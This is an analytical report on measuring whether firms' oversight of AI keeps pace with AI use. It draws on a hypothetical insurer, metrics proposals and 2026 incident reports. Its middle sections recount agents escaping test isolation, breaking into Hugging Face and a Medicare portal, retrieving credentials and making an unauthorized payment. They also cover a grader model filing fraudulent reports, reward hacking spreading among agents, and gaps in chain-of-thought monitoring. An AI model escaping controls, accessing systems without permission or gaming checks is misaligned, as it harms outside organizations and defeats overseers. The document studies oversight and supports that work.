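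An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily save people work either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared maintainers of projects that had adopted GitHub's AI reviewer with maintainers of projects that had not yet adopted it. The adopters' overall workload rose after adoption, partly because people submitted more changes. Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems expert programmers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time.

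### Proofs and judgment calls

AI checking is most convincing where a machine can test the result. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such proofs used to take experts years. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

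Anthropic has an interest in a good result, but this matters less than usual because a simple program can check every step of such a proof without anyone having to trust Claude or Anthropic. Where such automatic checks are possible, checking can grow as fast as the work.

A proof covers only the property it states. For example, one proof shows that test programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and their input stays below a set size. It doesn't show that the library does what its users want. Someone still has to decide which properties matter, and a wrong choice could be hard to notice. The hidden mistakes in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment all passed the automatic checks too.

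AI has done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Flipping a coin for each pair would usually score between 40 and 60 percent, so the best model barely did better than guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), and two scored near chance and one below it.

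Experts' labels are judgments, so some of the AI models' disagreement with them may be reasonable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that scientists who review the same manuscript agree only slightly more often than chance would predict. But people disagreed with the labels less than the models did, and newer models did no better than older ones, whereas earlier in the year AI reviewers had become much better at finding bugs.

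The insurer's work includes both kinds of task. Software can check that a payment stays within the policy's limit and that nobody has already paid the claim. Deciding whether a pipe burst suddenly or had leaked for months takes judgment. Catalini and colleagues' assumption that checking stays expensive looks wrong for the payment checks and more plausible for the pipe. The insurer should automate the payment checks and save its reviewers for questions that need judgment. It should then expect reviewers to spend longer on each claim, since the easy ones will be gone.

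### When agents copy each other's cheating

Agents can also influence one another, which changes how much oversight they need. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading AI models. Reward hacking is when an AI earns credit for a task without doing it as intended.

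Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

A rough calculation from these figures shows how cheating could grow faster than the number of agents. It assumes that 2 percent of agents cheat on their own and that 44 percent of those that see another agent cheat copy it, and it counts only one round of copying. If each agent sees the work of five others, about 10 percent will see cheating and about 6 percent of all agents will cheat. If each sees the work of 50 others, 64 percent will see cheating and about 29 percent will cheat. A company with ten times as many agents, each seeing the work of ten times as many others, would therefore have almost 50 times as many cheating agents.

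Companies don't have to connect their agents this way. If each agent still saw only five others, the number of cheating agents would grow tenfold along with the total. The experiments also don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary business; incident reports are a better source for that. But they show that the need for oversight can grow faster than the number of agents, even if the agents themselves are no worse.

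Vaid also found that rejecting a teammate's cheat did little to stop it from spreading. This is a problem for a company that relies on reviewers to catch faulty work one piece at a time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which people look at many results together and change the AI or the way it works to prevent further harm. If one of the insurer's agents found a way to close claims without examining them, a reviewer who noticed could reopen the claim. Someone would also have to find out which other agents had seen the trick and started using it, and the insurer's sparse log would help little with that.

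## What incident reports show about detection and response

Since July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has been searching its old records for AI misbehavior that nobody noticed or stopped at the time. It had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Unlike surveys of executives, these accounts include dates.

A useful incident report records at least when the failure began, when someone noticed it, when it stopped and when the people affected found out. Slow detection suggests that monitoring was missing or poor. If a firm notices a failure but takes weeks to stop it, the staff who noticed probably lacked the authority to act or didn't understand what they were seeing. Slow notification often means that nobody had decided in advance whom to tell. Who noticed first also matters, because a firm that learns of a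 failure from its victims was not monitoring well, however quickly it reacts afterward.

### Eight weeks of warnings

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way onto the internet and set up a message board to share what they learned. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June 27 alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

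| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents going online |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the message board but let the test continue |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity crashes a server; security staff rebuild it, which erases the message board, and testing resumes |
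| July 8 | Agents get back online and rebuild the message board |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 19 | A second alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |

Eight days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that made OpenAI act. But some of its staff had known since late May that agents were going online, and no one began stopping the tests until 54 days after the first unauthorized access. The leaders who handled the July server crash didn't know about the message board that colleagues had seen weeks earlier. Better detection alone would not have solved this, because people at the company already had the information.

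OpenAI also had more capacity for oversight than it used in this case, because it had a monitoring tool that it wasn't running on these tests. The tool is an AI model that reads the reasoning another model writes down as it works, called its "chain of thought", and flags suspicious plans. OpenAI ran such monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents' work.

According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in but did not prevent it.

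OpenAI has since made this monitoring mandatory whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the test.

The company also paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns to slow AI in this way, but this slowdown came only after an accident, as steamboat inspection did.

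The new monitoring may soon become less useful. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found the chain of thought of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about potential misbehavior. A company that relies on reading a model's reasoning may have to rebuild part of its oversight when the next model arrives.

### The email about Medicare

In June, OpenAI asked an experimental agent to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figure and broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to parliament.

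The agent got in early on June 19, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, 54 days later. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, after another 29 days. (Some reports give a total of 84 days instead of 83 because they mix American and Australian dates.)

OpenAI could find the breach in August only because it had kept records of what its agents did. Its review covered billions of training and test runs. Our hypothetical insurer, whose log contains only decisions and sums, couldn't run a search like this even if it had the money.

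The 29-day wait had a different cause. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared early findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The account was still inaccurate. The September 10 email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces a September 28 statement in which the company acknowledged that the agent had retrieved some. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records.

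The Australian government was also slow. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and nobody looked at the email for almost 36 hours. Cybersecurity staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, but the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, although the email had offered a briefing.

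An organization may therefore need to respond to AI failures even if it has no AI of its own. Stone (2026) objects to leaving public agencies with this work in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*. The time Australian officials spent on it is an externality, because OpenAI's test caused the cost and taxpayers bore it. If OpenAI ignored such costs when deciding how closely to monitor its tests, it probably monitored them less closely than would have been best for society.

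OpenAI responded faster to a later discovery. On September 29 it found that in June its agents had also accessed non-public bushfire data held by the state of New South Wales. It told the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). By then the Medicare breach was public and ministers had criticized the company, so its faster response may reflect political pressure as much as a better procedure.

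### How long each step took

Published accounts of other cases give fewer dates. Forlini describes an agent that got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. On June 26, another agent made a payment without permission from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, and OpenAI discovered the payment in September. On October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

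OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. Outside researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their findings on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters had reported that the company had known about the problem for weeks without disclosing it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

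| Case | From event to detection | From detection to containment | From detection to telling those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 8 days (though staff had seen earlier signs) | Began the same day; end unknown | About 2 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | Unknown | At least 29 days |
| New South Wales bushfire data | 13 to 17 weeks | Unknown | About 2 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 10 to 14 weeks | Unknown | Unknown |
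| Hospital bed data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public after about 16 weeks |
| Fraudulent reports by a grader | At most 10 days | Unknown | Unknown |

Containment times are mostly missing from the reports, perhaps because there was often nothing left to contain. A test run that ended in June does not need to be stopped in September. But the problem can continue for the people affected after the agent has stopped running. For example, anyone else who found the flaw in the Medicare portal could have used it until Services Australia learned of it.

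The long detection times are evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had large gaps in the spring, but they don't show how quickly it would notice a similar failure today. OpenAI began its search after the Hugging Face incident in July, so any case it found from May or June was bound to show a delay of weeks or months. The October case became public within ten days, which hints at improvement, but it is only one case. The table is also biased toward shorter delays, because it can't include failures that nobody has found yet, and those may have the longest delays.

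The hospital case shows how poor oversight can create more oversight work. An AI grader assessed the agent's answers, but it didn't consistently flag how the agent had obtained them and marked some as correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that training that rewards successful cheating makes future cheating more likely. If so, a weak grader misses failures and also increases the number that someone will have to catch later.

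### What OpenAI discloses about its spending

OpenAI's accounts don't show how much it normally spends on oversight. The closest figure is the cost of its search through old records. Kitson (2026) reports in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* that the search covers 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) and costs more than $500,000 a day. A full year at that rate would cost over $180 million.

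This amount was spent on one investigation and is not a safety budget. It may be high partly because OpenAI had not monitored these runs closely when they happened. A firm that spent more on routine monitoring might need to spend much less on investigations. OpenAI has also promised to put significantly more computing power into monitoring and has moved staff to security and safety work, but its account of the Hugging Face incident gives no amount for either.

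The lack of a figure doesn't show that the spending is small. As with the Sarbanes–Oxley controls, the spending may be hard to separate from other costs, because the same staff and computers can do both research and monitoring.

A published total for safety spending might not be very informative anyway. It would presumably include research on training safer models, which wouldn't help anyone notice a break-in. Outsiders learn more from OpenAI's description of where its monitors ran. The company could have spent heavily on safety and still monitored most coding agents but none of the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

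### Fixing flaws in a hurry

AI also makes security flaws easier to find, so other organizations have to respond faster. OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI expects many other companies' models to reach comparable abilities soon, and warns that defenders will have to prepare for attackers who use AI to work faster.

A firm that rushes to install a fix may cause an outage, but that doesn't necessarily mean it was careless. Suppose the hypothetical insurer has to install a security fix. Each day without it brings a 1 percent chance of an attack that would cost $500,000, or an average of $5,000 a day. Testing the fix takes two days and cuts the chance that installing it will cause a $200,000 outage from 10 percent to 2 percent. On average, testing therefore saves $16,000 in outage costs and adds $10,000 in attack costs, so the insurer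 should test first.

If AI makes attackers faster and the daily chance of an attack rises to 5 percent, two days of waiting cost $50,000. The insurer should then install the fix immediately and accept a higher risk of an outage. But if it had the staff and tools to test a fix in half a day, waiting would cost only $12,500, and testing would be worthwhile again. Faster attackers make the ability to test quickly more valuable. An insurer without this ability may be right to skip the test, even if it should have hired more testers a year earlier.

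### Why counting incidents is misleading

It is tempting to measure the oversight gap by counting incidents, but the number of reported incidents is the product of four things:

reported incidents = uses of AI × failures per use × share detected × share disclosed

The insurer's first year shows why incident counts can be a poor measure of oversight. In January its agents made 50 wrong decisions a week, and the ten reviewers, assuming they missed nothing, caught all of them. By December, if the error rate stayed at 5 percent, the agents made 500 a week and the reviewers still caught 50. An incident log would record 50 errors a week in both months, although the number missed had risen from zero to 450. If the insurer then bought screening software that helped the reviewers catch 450 errors a week, the log would record nine times as many incidents even though oversight had improved.

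OpenAI's published cases have the same problem. The company released its first six reports on September 16 and had published 19 a month later, but most of the events dated from May or June. The total rose because OpenAI searched for cases and disclosed them, so the increase isn't evidence that agents behaved worse in the autumn. The reports don't show that agents behaved better after June either, because OpenAI took months to find many of the earlier cases and may not yet have found some from August or September. A real decline in incidents is plausible, since OpenAI has blocked models from reaching the live internet during training and tests, but the counts can't establish it.

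The total also depends on what counts as one incident. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized agent activity by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The 17,000 wiki posts could count as one incident or thousands. Early counts tend to be too low. Within days of admitting its role in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that its agents had affected more outside organizations than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

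Companies also choose much of what they disclose, so a company that searches hard for incidents and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a voluntary process, less than two weeks after outsiders revealed the wiki episode. In early October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more cases would follow but that none would be as severe as those already public (Constantin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*, 2026).

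Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorized contact with the country's government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Anthropic's agents may have behaved better than OpenAI's, they may have done fewer tasks that involved looking up Australian statistics, or Anthropic may have searched less thoroughly. Comparing the two companies would require knowing how many runs each reviewed, how many of those had internet access, and how reliably each review would have caught a breach.

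Independent catalogs don't rely entirely on a company's own list, but they still depend on what becomes public. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each case by how far the agent overstepped and how much it tried to deceive people, which helps show how serious the known failures are. But METR adds cases as it finds them, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks agents carried out in total.

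Most databases also don't explain why failures happened or why nobody caught them sooner. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that because reporting is voluntary, the databases usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought. The timing of internal alerts and the decisions that followed matter at least as much for judging oversight capacity. In the Hugging Face case, a database entry that gave only the date and the damage would have omitted the warnings in May and June.

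Some entries in AI incident databases aren't incidents. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and of "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption*, an entry in the monitor, lists the publication of ISACA's governance poll as a hazard. An AI-generated explanation beside the entry notes that no harm had occurred. A researcher who used the monitor's entries to test whether weak governance leads to AI failures would therefore be counting a survey about weak governance as evidence.

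## How underinvestment in oversight could be measured

Companies have few figures besides incident counts that show how well they oversee AI. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of more than 670 people that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, ran in spring 2024. Asked what made it hard to report on AI governance, 61 percent of respondents named a lack of tangible metrics.

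Researchers could measure oversight by what firms spend on it, how much work employees put into it, how investors value it, or how well it performs in tests. To show that firms spend too little, researchers would also have to compare the cost of more oversight with the losses it would prevent.

### Adding up spending

Economists often measure an asset by adding up what firms have spent on it and subtracting what has worn out or gone out of date. For oversight, the calculation would be:

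oversight stock = (1 − depreciation rate) × last year's stock + this year's spending

Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply this rule to every kind of capital in their model. Suppose a large bank starts with nothing and spends $2 million, $3 million and $4 million on building oversight over three years. If the stock loses 20 percent of its value a year, the figures are:

| Year | Spending | Oversight stock | Tasks done by AI | Stock per task |
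|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $2 million | 10 million | $0.20 |
| 2 | $3 million | $4.6 million | 25 million | $0.18 |
| 3 | $4 million | $7.68 million | 60 million | $0.13 |

The bank doubled its yearly spending, but its AI did six times as many tasks. To keep the ratio at $0.20, it would have had to spend about $8.3 million in the third year.

The depreciation rate is largely a guess. The final ratio would be $0.10 at 50 percent a year and $0.15 with no depreciation. The ratio falls in both cases, but the choice of rate could matter more at a bank whose AI use grew slowly. A constant rate is also unrealistic if a new model can make half of the bank's checklists useless in a week.

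The data would have to come from firms' accounts, which rarely separate oversight from other work. Researchers would also need to count the time reviewers spend on current work as a yearly cost, not as part of the stock.

Existing budget figures are much cruder. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, includes a survey the institute ran with McKinsey, in which 41 percent of companies with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on putting responsible AI into practice. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, $25 million is less than 0.1 percent of revenue. Whether that is too little depends on what the company does with AI, which the budget figures don't show. The figures also include legal services and are for planned rather than actual spending.

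The main flaw of this approach is that it measures how much companies spend on oversight, not how well the oversight works. A bank that spends $1 million on a useless dashboard adds as much to its measured stock of oversight as a bank that spends the same amount training its reviewers well. A bank that finds a cheaper way to train reviewers appears to be neglecting oversight because it spends less.

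The method also misses oversight included in a subscription. Baslandze and colleagues conclude that firms adopting AI mostly rent intangible capital instead of building their own. If a vendor monitors its agents for all its customers, each customer benefits from monitoring that doesn't appear in its own oversight budget.

### Counting oversight work

Researchers could instead estimate how much of employees' time goes into oversight. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, did this for compliance with government rules, which firms also spread across many jobs. Their method had four steps:

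1. They searched 19,636 descriptions of job tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations, for words such as "regulation" and "statutes". They then removed false matches, such as "codes" that meant computer programs, which left 829 tasks.
2. They scored each of these tasks between 0 and 1, with lower scores for tasks that had several purposes or a less certain link to regulation.
3. They averaged the scores of all the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to the more important tasks. Compliance officers came out highest, at 34.3 percent of their working time.
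4. They combined these percentages with government data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces.

The average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on regulatory tasks between 2002 and 2014, or 3.33 percent under a broader definition that included tax compliance. The national total for 2014 ranged from $79 billion to $239 billion, depending on which tasks and firms were included. A measure of AI oversight would probably be at least as sensitive to its definition, because "checking AI output" could range from a formal audit to rereading an email.

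To apply the method to oversight, suppose our hypothetical insurer has a wage bill of $10 million. Its ten reviewers earn $780,000 of this and spend 80 percent of their time overseeing AI. Its claims adjusters earn $3 million and spend 5 percent of their time on it, and nobody else does any. Oversight then costs $624,000 in reviewers' time and $150,000 in adjusters' time, or 7.7 percent of the wage bill. Counting only employees with "reviewer" in their job title would miss about a fifth of this cost.

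Trebbi and colleagues' version of the measure gives an occupation the same percentage at every firm and in every year, a weakness that matters more for AI. If adjusters across the industry began spending a day a week checking AI agents, the measure wouldn't change until someone rewrote the task descriptions. Trebbi and colleagues also analyzed 14 million job postings to see how the same job differed between firms. Researchers who study AI oversight would need to repeat that analysis every year. This seems practical, since Babina and colleagues have used workers' job descriptions to measure organization capital.

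The compliance study also gives a reason not to treat a low percentage as neglect. The share of wages spent on compliance was about 47 percent higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms, and 18 percent higher than at the largest. The largest firms relied more on specialists, which is consistent with more efficient compliance work. A large insurer might similarly spend a smaller share of its wages on AI oversight because one good procedure covers all its offices.

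Trebbi and colleagues checked their estimates against federal agencies' forecasts of how many hours compliance would take. Depending on the definition, their total was between 49 and 121 percent of the agencies' figure. No official estimate seems to exist for AI oversight, so researchers would need to compare job descriptions with records of how some employees spend their time.

Counting employees' hours leaves out services that firms buy from outsiders. Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys in which outside advisers accounted for 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. The share could be much larger for AI oversight at firms that rent their AI. The main flaw is that hours don't measure how well people do the work. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants missed most of the hidden mistakes, but the time they spent would still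 count as oversight.

### AI governance jobs so far

The available job data are much less detailed than Trebbi and colleagues' estimates. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched postings in 22 countries for terms such as "responsible AI" and "AI governance". On average, the share of AI-related postings that used such terms rose from nearly zero in 2019 to 0.9 percent in 2025.

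If the share rose, these mentions grew faster than AI postings as a whole, whereas we would expect the opposite if oversight lagged. But even a small increase is fast growth when the starting number is near zero, and some employers may have adopted a fashionable phrase for work their staff already did. AI postings are also a poor measure of AI use, since the insurer could give its rented agents ten times as many claims without hiring any AI specialists.

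Indeed Hiring Lab reported that 4.2 percent of job postings mentioned AI at the end of 2025, and about 1 percent of US AI postings had mentioned responsible AI in March of that year. Multiplying these figures suggests that perhaps 4 in every 10,000 postings mention responsible AI. This small figure does not measure the share of jobs that involve overseeing AI.

Investment in AI oversight is hard to measure from job postings. In *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) analyzed 1,143 US privacy-related postings from the summer of 2025. About 51 percent mentioned artificial intelligence, but only 68, or 6 percent, had "AI" in the title. Employers often added AI governance to an existing job, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". Counting only postings with "AI" in the title would therefore miss much of the work, but counting every posting that mentions AI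 could include those that mention it only to describe the company's products. Yener and colleagues also point out that postings show what employers want, not whom they hire or what those people do.

Another frequently quoted figure seems to be a misreading. Stanford HAI's online summary *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that dedicated AI governance roles grew by 17 percent. In Stanford HAI's survey with McKinsey, however, 17 percent was the share of organizations that gave such roles primary responsibility for AI governance in 2025, up from 14 percent in 2024. The survey counts an organization once whether it employs one such person or fifty, so the result can't show how many jobs there are. The share of organizations where no function had primary responsibility fell from 9 to 5 percent, which is better evidence that companies are organizing this work more formally.

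Some organizations start working on oversight before they use AI. Sentinella and colleagues found that 30 percent of organizations not yet using AI were already working on AI governance, compared with nearly 90 percent of those using it. But a privacy association ran the survey, so respondents probably work at unusually careful organizations, and "working on" governance might mean only a couple of committee meetings.

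### Oversight and share prices

If oversight makes AI more valuable, investors should pay more for a company's AI investment when its oversight is strong. Researchers could test this by extending the market-value regression that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used for computers and research:

market value = value of other assets + a × AI investment + b × oversight + c × (AI investment × oversight)

Suppose oversight is scored 1 at companies where it is strong and 0 where it is weak. If a is 1.5 and c is 0.5, a dollar of AI investment is associated with $1.50 of market value at companies with weak oversight and $2.00 at those with strong oversight. That would be evidence that oversight and AI are complements, though well-run companies might be better at both.

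The regression would need data on share prices, AI investment and oversight for many listed companies. It would also work only if investors knew how good each company's oversight is, but at many companies even the executives can't describe it.

The main reason to expect a weak result is that losses are rare. If strong oversight lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million failure from 2 percent to 1 percent, it saves an average of $1 million a year. If investors pay ten times yearly earnings, that saving adds $10 million to the company's value, or 1 percent for a company worth $1 billion.

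Companies with similar assets can easily differ in value by 50 percent for reasons unrelated to oversight. With that much variation, researchers would need about 40,000 companies with strong oversight and 40,000 with weak oversight to reliably detect a 1 percent difference in value, and the United States has only a few thousand listed companies. Even if other data explained enough of the variation to reduce it to 10 percent, they would need about 1,600 companies in each group. Measuring how far shares fall on their worst days, as Ellul and Yerramilli did for banks, might reveal more than comparing average values.

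Share prices also leave out harm to other people, except where investors expect the company to pay for it. If an insurer's AI agents refuse valid claims and few customers complain, its profits rise. Investors might then value AI more highly at companies with weak oversight, even though better oversight would benefit society.

Even if investors value a dollar of oversight at more than a dollar, the company hasn't necessarily underinvested, since the extra value could reflect adjustment costs. If building some oversight costs $1 in training and another $1 in lost output, investors would be expected to value it at $2 when the company has bought the right amount.

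### Planted errors and shutdown drills

A direct test of oversight avoids many of these problems. An outside team could add 100 invented claims with known errors to the insurer's queue and count how many the reviewers and screening software caught. If they caught 70, the true detection rate for errors of this kind would probably be between 60 and 80 percent.

Chan and colleagues propose a similar test for AI companies, in which researchers tell an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws into code, then measure the percentage of attempts that the company's oversight catches. Because this is a controlled experiment, Chan and colleagues treat the result as a measure of oversight capacity rather than of oversight achieved in practice. Reviewers who do well in an announced test may still rush through their ordinary work.

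A shutdown drill would measure how long it takes to halt a system after someone reports a fault, including the time needed to reach a person who can stop it. Suppose the insurer's engineer can stop the agents in two minutes, but it takes three hours to reach the engineer on a Saturday night. A test of the shutdown button alone would miss those three hours. Agents that settle 10,000 claims a week around the clock would settle almost 180 during the delay. If the fault made every decision wrong, at a cost of $400 each, the delay would cost about $71,000.

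Experts can estimate how many real errors escape review by rechecking a random sample of finished work. Suppose they examine 400 claims that have passed through the insurer's whole process and find eight wrong decisions. That 2 percent error rate implies about 200 escaped errors among 10,000 weekly claims. With so few errors in the sample, the true number could plausibly be from about 90 to 390, so the insurer would need a larger sample to detect a modest improvement.

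Chan and colleagues suggest keeping similar records for AI-generated code and research. For each piece of work in a sample, a company would record who reviewed it, whether AI helped with the review, what defects people found and when, and how serious the defects were. If defects became more common while the amount of oversight stayed the same, the need for oversight would have grown.

The main flaw of these tests is that they can include only errors someone has thought of. A high score might mean only that reviewers have learned to spot the usual test cases. Planting too many errors can also make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common, as Epping and colleagues found with pictures of blood cells. Testers should keep planted errors about as rare as real ones, even though this makes the test slower.

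### Which of the 14 metrics measure oversight

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Four cover automation or AI progress but not oversight: AI's scores on research tasks, improvements in computing efficiency, how companies divide their computing power, and computing's share of research spending. The table shows the other ten and how feasible they judge each to be.

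| Metric | What it helps to measure | Feasibility | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sabotage | Capacity | Low to moderate | Needs a realistic copy of the company's systems |
| Staff surveys on how much AI helps | Capacity | High | People may misjudge how much it helps |
| Number and performance of researchers | Capacity and oversight achieved | Moderate to high | Performance is hard to compare |
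| How researchers spend their time | Oversight achieved | Moderate | Tracking raises privacy concerns |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Oversight achieved and demand | Low to moderate | Companies must decide which decisions count |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Oversight achieved and demand | Low to moderate | People disagree about what a defect is |
| People, AI, and both together on the same tasks | Demand | Moderate | Skilled participants are expensive |
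| Tests for misaligned behavior, such as sabotage | Demand | High | Models may notice that it is a test |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | Demand | Low to moderate | Companies need good monitoring to notice them |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | Demand | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The two metrics that come closest to showing whether oversight works, defects in AI-generated work and planted sabotage, are among the hardest to collect. Staff surveys are easy to run, but a researcher who says AI helps with reviewing code may not know how many mistakes still get through. None of the 14 metrics measures how quickly a company can halt a system, so a shutdown drill would be a useful addition.

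Chan and colleagues are inconsistent about how feasible it is to measure AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Their summary lists this metric among the most feasible starting points for tracking oversight, but their detailed assessment rates its feasibility as low to moderate. The questionnaire is simple, but it is hard to agree on which research decisions are high-stakes. An insurer might find this easier, since it could start with claims above a certain sum.

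Companies may also be reluctant to publish the most useful results. Chan and colleagues rate records of defects and subversion attempts as moderately to highly sensitive, because they could expose weaknesses or damage confidence in a company's products. They suggest that governments collect some metrics confidentially and perhaps publish only totals for the industry.

### What one more reviewer is worth

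Even perfect measurements of AI use and oversight wouldn't be enough to identify underinvestment. The bank's oversight stock per task fell from $0.20 to $0.13, but this could be the right decision if its AI became more reliable or the new tasks were less risky. Hiring Lab has the same difficulty with its job data. It says companies are underinvesting if the best share of responsible AI postings is above the current 1 percent, but acknowledges that the best share is unknown.

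The missing information is what additional oversight would save. Suppose an insurer is considering a senior reviewer who would cost $150,000 a year. Each error that the reviewer caught would save the insurer $400 and claimants $600. Whether the insurer should hire the reviewer depends on how many errors the reviewer would catch that currently escape:

| Extra errors caught a year | Insurer's savings | Total savings | What this means |
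|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $40,000 | $100,000 | Hiring isn't worthwhile for the insurer or society |
| 300 | $120,000 | $300,000 | Not hiring is right for the insurer but leaves society worse off |
| 500 | $200,000 | $500,000 | Hiring is worthwhile for both |

If there are 100 extra errors, there is no shortfall, no matter how fast the ratio of reviewers to AI agents has fallen. If there are 300 extra errors, the insurer would lose $30,000 by hiring, so not hiring makes financial sense for the company. But society loses $150,000 a year if the insurer doesn't hire, which is social underinvestment.

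With 500, the insurer should want the reviewer in its own interest. If it started recruiting as soon as this became clear but needs a year to find and train someone, its oversight lags behind its use of AI. The delay costs it $50,000, though perhaps it couldn't have acted sooner. If it isn't recruiting at all, it is underinvesting even when judged only by its own interests. A survey that year would find the same number of reviewers in either case, so researchers should also ask about vacancies and budgets.

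An insurer could find out how many more errors an extra reviewer would catch by adding one to each of several randomly chosen offices for a few months and comparing the number of errors caught there with the number caught in other offices.

The $600 loss to claimants is harder to estimate than the insurer's $400, because the insurer's records include refunds and legal costs but not the losses of people who never learned that a refusal was wrong. Researchers could recheck refused claims and interview a sample of the people affected. Their estimate would still be uncertain, and whether there is underinvestment in the middle row depends on it, since hiring there would not be worthwhile for society if claimants lost less than $100 per error.

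### Following the same firms for five years

A feasible study could follow about 500 firms for five years. It should concentrate on work where experts can later establish whether the AI was right, such as insurance claims and software. Each year, researchers would record:

- how many tasks AI does at each firm and what it may do without approval;
- how much the firm spends on lasting oversight, how many hours its staff spend on checking, and what oversight it buys from vendors;
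- how many planted errors it catches, how quickly it halts its AI in a drill, and how many errors experts find in a sample of finished work.

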